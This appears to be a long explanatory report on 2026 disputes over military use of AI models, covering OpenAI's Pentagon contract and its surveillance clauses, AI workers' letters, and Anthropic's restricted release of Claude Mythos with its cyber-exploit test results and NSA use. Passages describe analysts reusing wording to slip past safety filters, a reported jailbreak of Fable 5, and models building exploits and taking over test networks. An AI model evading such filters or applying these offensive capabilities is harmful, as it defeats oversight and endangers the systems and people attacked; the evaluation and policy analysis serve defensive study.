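OpenAI puts more weight on its technical safeguards. Its models run only on cloud servers, not on drones or other equipment in the field. The company also runs what it calls a safety stack. This includes classifiers, which are programs that check whether anyone is crossing a red line, and OpenAI can update them as it likes. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

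OpenAI argues that cloud servers cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need a model on board. In Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, anonymous writers who had consulted a national security lawyer reply that a model in a data centre could steer a drone remotely, as human pilots already do. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, defends the company's argument in a personal post, Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). He points out that autonomous drones are attractive mainly because they keep working when the enemy jams their radio link, and a drone that relied on a cloud model would not. This is a good answer for small attack drones, but it does not cover software that chooses targets for people to strike. Barak expects that the military may eventually use OpenAI's models to help with that, and he wants very extensive testing first.

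Barak also argues that filters do not have to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because it takes place on such a large scale. A terrorist using a chatbot, by contrast, may need only one success in hundreds of attempts. If filters caught only 1% of prohibited requests, and each request had the same independent chance of being caught, a surveillance programme that made 1,000 requests would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping notice.

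Real requests are not independent, though. An analyst who finds wording that gets past the filters can reuse it a million times. Requests can also look innocent one by one. Barak imagines a tax agency that replaces its staff with AI and then investigates its leaders' political enemies. Each AI agent carries out an ordinary audit and cannot tell why officials chose the person it is auditing. A filter that examined the audits separately would also lack that information.

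If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company has much more practical control than Anthropic had. Anthropic could not see what military users asked or change a model once the Pentagon had it. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, says the public debate has focused on "the wrong question" and suggests that OpenAI's control of its servers and safeguards might restrict the military more than the contract terms Anthropic wanted (Tillipman 2026).

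This is also close to the danger Emil Michael described when he called Anthropic a supply chain risk, that a supplier could interfere with a model in use. The Pentagon may have accepted it from OpenAI because it trusted OpenAI more, or because an unpublished clause limits what OpenAI can block. Astral Codex Ten asked OpenAI to publish the language that guarantees its control, since nearly everything else depends on it. The question became more pressing in June, when President Trump told national security agencies to ensure that no company could block or weaken an AI system their staff rely on. A filter that stops a lawful request is hard to reconcile with that order unless the agency obtains an exception.

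### The amendment of 2 March

Altman soon admitted in an internal memo that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the deal, which he said "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Fortune, 2026). On 2 March OpenAI announced two new clauses.

The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". This is broader than the original ban, which covered only unconstrained monitoring, but the word "intentionally" narrows it in a new way.

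Under the second clause, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal data. The clause addresses Amodei's complaint about purchased data.

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Neither of the new clauses includes this exclusion. Barak says that OpenAI's leaders promised to publicly announce any change to the exclusion. The clauses on weapons and high-stakes decisions did not change, and OpenAI's announcement mentions no later amendment.

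The Pentagon accepted the second clause surprisingly quickly. Michael had complained that Anthropic wanted to stop the military from collecting public information about people in bulk, yet a few days later the Pentagon agreed to wording that seems to forbid much of this. Perhaps it badly needed a replacement for Claude. It may also have found it easier to state its own "understanding" than to accept a supplier's prohibition, and its lawyers may think the difference gives the military some leeway.

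### A request for purchased location data

As an example of what the terms would allow, a Pentagon office could buy phone location records from a broker and ask OpenAI's model which phones were at a protest in Chicago and where their owners live. Samir Jain, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Fortune (2026) that the government may lawfully buy such data and that no law stops it from using AI to analyse the data in bulk.

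The original clauses might well have allowed the request. The office would have needed a foreign intelligence purpose, such as a suspicion that another government had helped organise the protest. Its lawyers could have cited internal rules as the constraint on its monitoring.

Under the amended clauses, most people would say that the request is prohibited, because the office is deliberately using purchased data to monitor Americans. On that reading the contract restricts more than the law does. But a Pentagon lawyer who wanted to approve the request would have several arguments:

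- The ban has to be "consistent with applicable laws", so it forbids only what the law forbids. This argument is weak, since it would leave the reference to purchased data with no effect, and courts generally try to give every clause some meaning.
- A single search of old records is not "tracking" or "monitoring", which suggest something that continues over time. The contract excerpts do not define either word, so this argument might succeed.
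- The office was looking for foreign agents and obtained information about Americans only incidentally. This is probably the best of the three arguments, because intelligence agencies have relied on similar reasoning for years. EFF calls the word "deliberate" a red flag for this reason.

The outcome therefore depends on the details of the request. The table applies the published clauses to four versions of it.

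| Request, using purchased data | Original clauses | Amended clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one American's phone for a month, with no foreign connection | Doubtful, for lack of a foreign intelligence purpose | Prohibited |
| List everyone at one protest, in a single search | Allowed if the office claims a foreign intelligence purpose | Prohibited on a natural reading, but open to dispute |
| Find a foreign spy's contacts, some of them American | Allowed | Probably allowed |
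| Any of these, for the NSA | Same as above | Not available without a new agreement |

Before the amendment, OpenAI denied that its terms had such a gap. According to a report from The Verge, republished by TechYes, a spokesperson said that the Pentagon had not requested help with such bulk analysis and that the agreement ruled it out. The company then rewrote the terms, which suggests that it came to see the original wording as inadequate, or at least as impossible to defend in public.

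### Can a supplier hold the government to its word?

Many critics doubted that any contract wording would be an effective safeguard. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". In the TechYes report, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, said that "every bad intelligence scandal in the last 30 years had a legal memo" declaring it lawful. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, objected to the contract's reliance on Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering. He said the NSA uses it to tap communication lines abroad that also carry Americans' messages. The later exclusion of the NSA answers part of his objection, as long as the exclusion lasts.

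Even a contract clause that only repeats the law has some value. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that OpenAI generally could not sue over other people's Fourth Amendment rights. But if the government breaks a promise in the contract, OpenAI can claim a breach, and the company says it could then terminate the agreement.

OpenAI would have to discover the breach before it could use that right. Its filters and cleared staff give it a better chance of doing so than Google, which has no obvious way to see what happens on an isolated military network. However, the lawyer Astral Codex Ten consulted was very sceptical that the Pentagon would let OpenAI's staff take a meaningful part in sensitive work.

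OpenAI would then have to act on what it found. If it withdrew over an ambiguous clause and a court later sided with the Pentagon, it might owe damages. It would also know what had happened to Anthropic. A company in that position would probably tolerate a lot before terminating the contract. OpenAI has said publicly that it does not expect the government to violate the terms.

The critics and OpenAI also disagree about what happens if the rules change. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's surveillance and weapons rules, so the Pentagon would still have to meet those standards if Congress or the Pentagon relaxed them. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whose view Astral Codex Ten cites, is confident that the published wording does not hold the Pentagon to today's rules.

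In the weapons clause of OpenAI's contract, the sentence on testing cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 by its date, which helps OpenAI's case. But the sentence that bans the model from directing weapons refers only to "Department policy", without a date. Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June. If the new version requires less human control, the Pentagon can argue that the contract also requires less.

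*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) calls this approach "regulation by contract" and considers it "profoundly inadequate". The published terms support this judgment only in part. The amended surveillance clauses probably go beyond the law, while the weapons clause mostly follows it. The technical safeguards could matter more than either, but OpenAI has published too little about them for outsiders to tell.

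### The open letters

In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", employees at Google and OpenAI asked their companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" against the Pentagon's terms. They wanted both companies to refuse permission for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

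The title describes a bargaining problem. A company that refuses alone may lose its contract to a rival and be punished as well, so each has a reason to give in if it expects the other to do so. If both refuse, the Pentagon has fewer alternative suppliers, but xAI's willingness to supply the military weakened this plan. The companies also may not have been free to coordinate. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, OpenAI and Anthropic never discussed terms because OpenAI believed that antitrust law prevented it from doing so.

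*Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (Axios, 2026) reported on 27 February that more than 200 people had signed the letter. Engadget later counted over 450, of whom almost 400 worked at Google. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March. OpenAI had made its agreement on 27 February. Many people therefore signed after the letter had failed at one of the two companies.

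Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that unions and other groups representing workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a broader demand that their employers refuse the Pentagon's terms if they "or the frontier labs they invest in" signed further contracts. This would have pressured OpenAI through Microsoft, one of its largest investors.

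### The employees' court brief

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting their competitor. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counts 37 signatories, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. The employees signed in their personal capacities, and the companies did not file the brief, despite the article's title. The employees also filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit four days later.

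The workers' case was partly technical. They wrote that the best available systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", as quoted in *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) by Protect Democracy, whose lawyers represented them. They also described the limits that developers set as a safeguard against "catastrophic misuse", according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*. They accepted that there are "various ways to establish these guardrails" and did not insist that a supplier's contract is the best place for them. Someone could therefore believe their warnings about the technology and still prefer that Congress write the rules.

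The employees also argued that punishing Anthropic would harm public debate about the risks of AI. It would discourage suppliers from telling the Pentagon about flaws and give managers at other companies a reason to keep their own experts from warning the public. This would also hurt the government, because officials who plan for terrorism or cyberattacks depend on the same experts to tell them when a model has become dangerous.

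It is unclear how much of this has happened. Hundreds of people signed the open letter after Hegseth announced the designation, so the designation did not immediately silence individual employees. But the Pentagon had punished a company, and employees who speak for themselves do not put a contract at risk in the same way. A better test would be whether AI companies now publish fewer or milder warnings about their own models, and nobody seems to have measured that.

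### A resignation and a qualified defence

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics operations at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March. In a statement quoted by Oreskovic (2026), she said that AI "has an important role in national security" and that leaving "wasn't an easy call". She objected that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" "deserved more deliberation than they got".

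This is partly a complaint about procedure, and Altman had conceded much of it five days earlier when he admitted that the company had rushed. His amendment evidently did not satisfy her. It left the weapons clause unchanged and did not require a court to approve any surveillance.

Several news reports called Kalinowski OpenAI's robotics chief. According to a correction in The Decoder (2026), she was not a researcher and did not lead robotics engineering. Her departure was still a loss to the company, which had hired her from Meta, where she built the Orion augmented-reality headset. But she did not work on the language models the Pentagon was buying, so her resignation is weak evidence of what the people who build them think.

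Barak, who works on AI research at OpenAI, stayed at the company. He would rather it worked on science, healthcare and education than on anything related to weapons or spying, and he called Anthropic's possible designation "terrible". Yet he thought the agreement gave OpenAI a chance to set a better standard. He wants AI companies to treat mass surveillance and other threats to democracy as they would the risk of biological weapons, by testing how much a model could contribute to them and reporting publicly on the process. He was pleased that OpenAI would start with less sensitive work and leave the intelligence agencies until later. But he warned that it was too soon to "declare victory", because the real test would be whether the safeguards worked.

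Barak and Kalinowski both accept that AI has a place in national defence, and both worry about surveillance and autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether someone with those worries should stay and work on the safeguards, so it is misleading to divide AI workers into supporters and opponents of military work.

### What AI workers think

No one appears to have published a representative survey of AI workers' views on the Pentagon's terms, and the letters are a poor substitute. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so even 800 signatures would be less than 1% of its staff. But most of the other employees do not build AI models, and some who agreed with the letter may have been afraid to sign it. Others may support military work but see no reason to organise a letter in favour of what their employer is already doing.

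A useful survey would take a random sample of people who develop frontier models and let them answer anonymously. It would also ask about particular uses rather than "military AI" in general, because an engineer might approve of missile defence, have doubts about target selection and oppose the analysis of purchased data on Americans.

### How the companies and the government responded

OpenAI's managers made some concessions. They renegotiated the surveillance terms within days and told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. They had also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and try to settle its dispute with Anthropic. But they kept the contract, and Altman defended the principle behind it, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. He apparently had Amodei in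 mind.

The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's amendment and planned a working group where AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials would discuss privacy and national security. It did not follow OpenAI's advice about Anthropic, and Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, the day after the amendment. Google's managers had seen both the letter and Anthropic's punishment by the time they signed their own, apparently weaker agreement in late April.

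## Claude Mythos: limited release and use by the NSA

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to a few dozen organisations but not to the public. The company first had to decide who could be a customer, whereas the disputes over Google's and OpenAI's contracts concerned what a customer may do with a model. Within two weeks, reporters learned that the NSA had access. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March.

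### Why Anthropic held the model back

A zero-day is a vulnerability that a program's makers don't yet know about. To use one, an attacker has to find it and then build an exploit for it. Earlier models could often find zero-days but rarely build exploits for them.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. Because the company was worried about the model's abilities, it first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage internal systems, which it had never done with an earlier model. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems without human help. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give the model's skill at building exploits as a main reason for the limited release in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They worried most that it could combine several weaknesses into a complete attack.

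Anthropic chose to limit the release of Claude Mythos, though no written rule required it to. Anthropic explains in the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks, that the decision did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. It judged that catastrophic risks remained low. Another company with an equally capable model could therefore have sold it to anyone.

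In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares Anthropic's decision to limit the model's release with OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. He argues that OpenAI acted on a vague fear, whereas Anthropic knew that a general release would have let anyone with a credit card obtain exploits for almost all the world's software. But GPT-2 also shows that a developer can be wrong about the danger of its own model. Warnings about a model can also serve as advertising for it. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that one Trump administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics". The test results are better evidence of how dangerous Mythos is than either side's motives.

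### What the model could do

Anthropic's researchers compared Claude Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. In one test, both models tried to build exploits for Firefox flaws that the browser's makers had already fixed. In another, the models looked for flaws in about a thousand open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst damage on a five-point scale, with full control of the program as the highest grade. The table also includes results from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had each model attempt a simulated attack on a company's network ten times.

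| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Open-source programs fully taken over | 0 | 10 |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | 16 steps | 22 steps |
| Complete network takeovers, out of ten attempts | 0 | 3 |

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, also report that the model found a flaw that can be used to crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and the search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, although the researchers acknowledge that an attacker would struggle to exploit it. It failed to build a working exploit for a flaw in software that keeps cloud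 customers' systems apart.

The most worrying evidence of uplift in their account is an anecdote about Anthropic engineers with no formal security training, who asked the model one evening for a way to take over a computer remotely and had a complete, working exploit by morning. No comparison group tried the same task with only a search engine, but few untrained people could do it in a night without the model.

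Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws. Outsiders could not check most of them, because software makers had fully repaired fewer than 1%, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. The company released digital fingerprints of some reports so that it could later prove it had written them in April. It also hired security specialists, who reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Anthropic's total of several thousand is based on the assumption that the unreviewed reports are about as accurate.

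The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* provides a check from outside the company. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles; before April 2025, no model could solve any. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulation that the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. It could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment.

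These networks were easier to attack than most real ones because they had no staff or software monitoring for intruders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them. The institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

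A month later the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six attempts out of ten and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts, the first result on The Last Ones is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The success on Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to luck. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

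The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build exploits, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. It found less evidence of a large improvement in finding flaws. Twenty-one organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average, but they had also begun to spend far more looking for them. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the maintainers already used.

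### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its access scheme Project Glasswing. The launch partners were 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, to scan their own and open-source code. Anthropic did not name these additional organisations.

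The partners could use Mythos Preview only for defensive security work, and Anthropic's usage policy still applied. Anthropic asked them to share as much as they could of what they learned, and promised to publish its own findings within 90 days. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

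On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, making around 200 in total, though many news reports gave the total as 150. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published by Anthropic, describes the test for admission as whether a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

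In October, Anthropic made the scheme part of a larger programme with three levels of access, which security teams can apply for. Glasswing members moved to the "Specialized Access" level.

### Should defenders go first?

Anthropic's main argument for the scheme was that it could give the makers of important software time to find and repair many flaws before attackers had the means to find them. In June it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. Carlini and colleagues compare AI models to fuzzers, programs that feed random data into software until something breaks. Security experts once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard tool for defenders. The researchers expect the same of AI in the long run, though they warn that attackers could benefit more in the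 short run if developers release models carelessly.

Epoch AI's findings strengthen this argument in one respect. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, which older models already did well, while attackers also need exploits. If Mythos Preview's biggest advance was in building exploits, withholding it hindered attackers more than it hindered the excluded defenders. Those defenders still lost a way to prove that suspected flaws were real, which would have saved them from chasing false alarms.

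A head start is only useful if people repair the flaws in time. Suppose a widely used program has 300 serious flaws, its volunteers can fix 20 a month, and attackers get an equally good model after nine months. The volunteers will have fixed 180 by then, leaving 120 for the attackers to look for. Anthropic acknowledged in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying and repairing them. Many partners were also using the model to write repairs, but somebody still had to check them.

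Fixing a flaw can help attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what was wrong. To test how quickly Mythos could take advantage of this, Anthropic gave it 21 flaws in the core of Microsoft Windows that had become public after its training data ended. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model produced its first demonstration of an attack within 31 minutes and could crash the system through 18 of the flaws. Mythos also built eight full exploits, each in six hours or less. Once attackers have such a model, an organisation that takes a month to install updates will be in danger for most of that month.

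Those organisations were also the least likely to be in the scheme. A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that under-resourced state and local agencies run many American water and power systems, while the largest companies are better equipped. Glasswing helped such agencies indirectly when it made the software they buy safer, and the June expansion brought in some utilities. But Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best tools, and its 200 partners were at most about 0.1% of that number.

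Independent researchers were mostly left out too. In *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation*, Curry (2026) noted that the British institute had access but argued that more outside experts might need access, because otherwise nobody could judge the model's real abilities and risks.

Anthropic picked the members and kept most of their names secret, so the public could not check whether it had chosen well. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists the countries in the June expansion, based on press reports. All were friendly to the United States, including France, Japan and India. A hospital in a country outside the group may run the same software as one in Paris, and its patients are just as vulnerable. Membership also gives a security firm a commercial advantage, because it can offer customers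 the findings of the best model and a competitor outside the group cannot.

Anthropic suggested that an independent body representing companies and governments might eventually take over such projects. This would address the complaint about one company's power, but setting up the body would take time, and the model's lead might last only six months. A government could act faster, though officials might favour their friends. For the first few months, a private company choosing on stated criteria was probably the least bad option, but that does not excuse the secrecy about its choices.

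### Officials ask for the model

Anthropic had discussed Mythos Preview's abilities with US officials before it announced the model. Civilian agencies soon wanted to use it. The model could help the Energy Department and the Treasury find vulnerabilities in the power grid and the banks, which they help protect. When agencies asked whether they could use it, the White House budget office said it was looking into the matter. There were few legal obstacles, because Judge Lin's March injunction had suspended President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products.

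An administration official told Axios that only the Pentagon had a reason to keep fighting Anthropic. Their dispute was about weapons and surveillance, which mattered little to another department worried about "the Chinese attacking the energy grid". The official said there was progress with the White House but not with the Pentagon.

On 17 April Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day that both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the company's other dealings with the government. A Trump adviser said the matter had gone to Wiles so that she could hear Amodei out and "plot a way forward". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House had meanwhile put its National Cyber Director in charge of responding to the model's dangers, with help from the NSA's hackers.

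By the end of the month, White House staff were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 29 April, quotes one person familiar with the work who described it as a way to "save face and bring em back in".

### What the NSA did with it

The NSA was using Mythos Preview without waiting for the guidance, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on 19 April. One of them said that others in the Pentagon were using it too. The sources did not know what it was being used for. Most organisations with access were using it to look for flaws in their own systems.

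TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* later reported that the NSA began with its own systems, then tested Microsoft's, and by June was exploring offensive use. Other reports make the stronger claim that the NSA was already carrying out attacks with the model. Both accounts rely on the Financial Times, and the public evidence does not settle which is right. Tom's Hardware adds that a handful of Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt Mythos to specialised uses.

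Hacking foreign governments does not cross either of Anthropic's red lines, and its policy for military customers already allowed attacks on computer systems. But it conflicts with the terms of Project Glasswing, which gave partners the model for defence only, so the NSA presumably needed separate permission. The agency also has a conflict of interest, because if it finds a flaw that it would like to use against a foreign network, it has a reason to keep the flaw secret, which would leave it unrepaired in American hospitals too. The reports do not explain how the NSA handles such cases.

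Some of this use may have continued after the export-control order cut off some NSA analysts in June, though the evidence is thin. In August, Antipov (2026) claimed in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, a report on a Russian security news site, that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks.

### The contract and Americans' data

In May the New York Times reported that Wiles had authorised the NSA to keep using Anthropic's model despite the designation. According to the story, which appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), the reason was that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia chips that the spy agencies' classified data centres did not have, while Mythos could run on older ones. The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy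 better equipment, but Congress had not yet agreed, and building the data centres would take a long time. Until then, the NSA could not easily replace Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon also did not cover the NSA.

Officials told the newspaper that Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified contract. It left out the phrase "any lawful use" and included an exception "to ensure that the AI model is not used on Americans' data". The White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies.

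If this is accurate, it badly weakens the claim that no supplier may limit how the government uses AI. While the administration was defending Anthropic's blacklisting in court, it was about to accept a limit much like one of the two it had punished the company for keeping. The customer, the NSA, was part of the department that had blacklisted the company.

But the evidence is limited. The officials spoke anonymously about a contract that had not yet been signed and whose text is secret. Anthropic and the NSA declined to comment. A White House spokesman complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but did not deny any specific one. It is therefore unclear whether the NSA is now bound by the term the officials described in May.

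The phrase "Americans' data" is also ambiguous. Under a strict reading, the NSA would have to remove every American's messages from the foreign communications it collects before the model processed any of them. That is hardly possible, and it would go further than Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance. A looser reading might only forbid analysts from deliberately searching for Americans, which might add little to existing rules.

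The officials' explanation for accepting the limit suggests that they gave up little. The law already bans the NSA and the CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States and restricts what they may collect on Americans abroad. Pentagon officials said that fighting forces needed more freedom, and the White House did not think that spy agencies did. On that view, the demand for "any lawful use" suits some customers, and a government can drop it when it needs the product. The contract would not show that the Pentagon could accept Anthropic's other limit, on autonomous weapons, because the NSA presumably had no plans to use Mythos to control them.

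### Senator Warner's remark

On 11 June, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate banking hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him this. Warner was arguing for compulsory tests of powerful models before release.

The Economist quoted the remark on 14 June, and it spread across social media about a week later, according to Tom's Hardware. On 21 June the news app Inshorts ran a summary by Mishra (2026), *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, whose title left out the word "almost" from the remark. Others wrote that the NSA had confirmed a breach, or that the model had hacked the agency.

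Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, posted that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was authorised red-teaming of internal networks, not an attack on the NSA. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Joshi thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and he regretted quoting the remark without caveats. On 23 June an unnamed official told Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

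The official's version differs from Warner's in the same way that finding a flaw differs from building an exploit. Someone who hears that a model found flaws in a secret network may well say that it got in. But the corrections do not prove Warner wrong. They come from anonymous officials who had reason to reassure the public, just as Warner had reason to alarm it. Rudd has not publicly described what he said, and the NSA declined to comment.

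The test is hard to interpret because the public does not know how many systems the red team tried, whether Mythos got into any of them, how much the human testers did, or what access they started with. Red teams often begin with an ordinary employee's account to see how far an intruder could get from there. An outsider attacking a classified network would first have to reach it, which is difficult because such networks are not connected to the internet. The NSA also hasn't said how long its own hackers would have needed without the model. If they could have found the same flaws in a day, finding them in hours with Mythos would not be very remarkable.

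Such rumours are a particular problem for worst-case planning. A planner who weighs probabilities can treat a second-hand remark as weak evidence and adjust slightly, but one who looks only for the gravest plausible outcome may accept it in full, because a general said it to a senator and nobody can disprove it. Each retelling dropped a qualification and added no evidence, so the version that reached most people was the most frightening and the least reliable. Warner didn't need the rumour for his argument, because a model that finds flaws in classified systems within hours is reason enough to test such models before release.

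### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June, the day after the Inshorts headline, the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cyber security agencies published a joint warning, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months", and that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence.

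The statement names no model and gives no probabilities. CyberScoop interpreted it as a forecast that advanced hacking abilities would become widely available within the year, even though AI companies were restricting access to them. The statement is vaguer than CyberScoop's reading, but the forecast was reasonable. By July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in what appears to be the British institute's simulation, one more than Opus 4.6 and five fewer than Mythos Preview in April. Because Kimi K3's weights are public, no company can decide who may use it.

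The agencies' advice was more ordinary than their warning. They told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install software fixes faster, replace software that its makers no longer support, limit who can log in, and practise responding to a break-in. They also recommended using AI for defence. Most of these steps make sense whether the danger arrives in three months or three years, so organisations can take them without settling the argument about Mythos. The steps are hardest for the small water and power utilities that Project Glasswing largely left out, which often run old equipment and have few people to update it.

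## The export-control order on Anthropic's models, June 2026

Anthropic had largely decided for itself who could use Claude Mythos Preview. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took that kind of decision away from the company for 18 days by ordering it to keep foreigners off its two newest models. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on frontier models |
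| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the treasury secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic shuts down both models |
| 26 June | The department lets listed partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
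| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### What the executive order asks of developers

The White House's order of 2 June gives federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for AI developers, and requires nothing of the companies themselves. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give officials access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and help officials choose those partners.

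The wording "up to" also permits a shorter period. An earlier draft, which the administration rejected in May, allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also states that this section does not authorise a compulsory licence or government approval before a release.

Other parts of the order deal with cyber defence. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators work together to find and fix software flaws. The Department of Homeland Security must make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Project Glasswing had mostly missed organisations like these.

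The agencies had not yet written the framework when Anthropic released its new models a week later. Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026) reports that officials still complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. The officials can only have meant the spirit of the order, since the company had no procedure to follow.

### From release to shutdown

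Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch.

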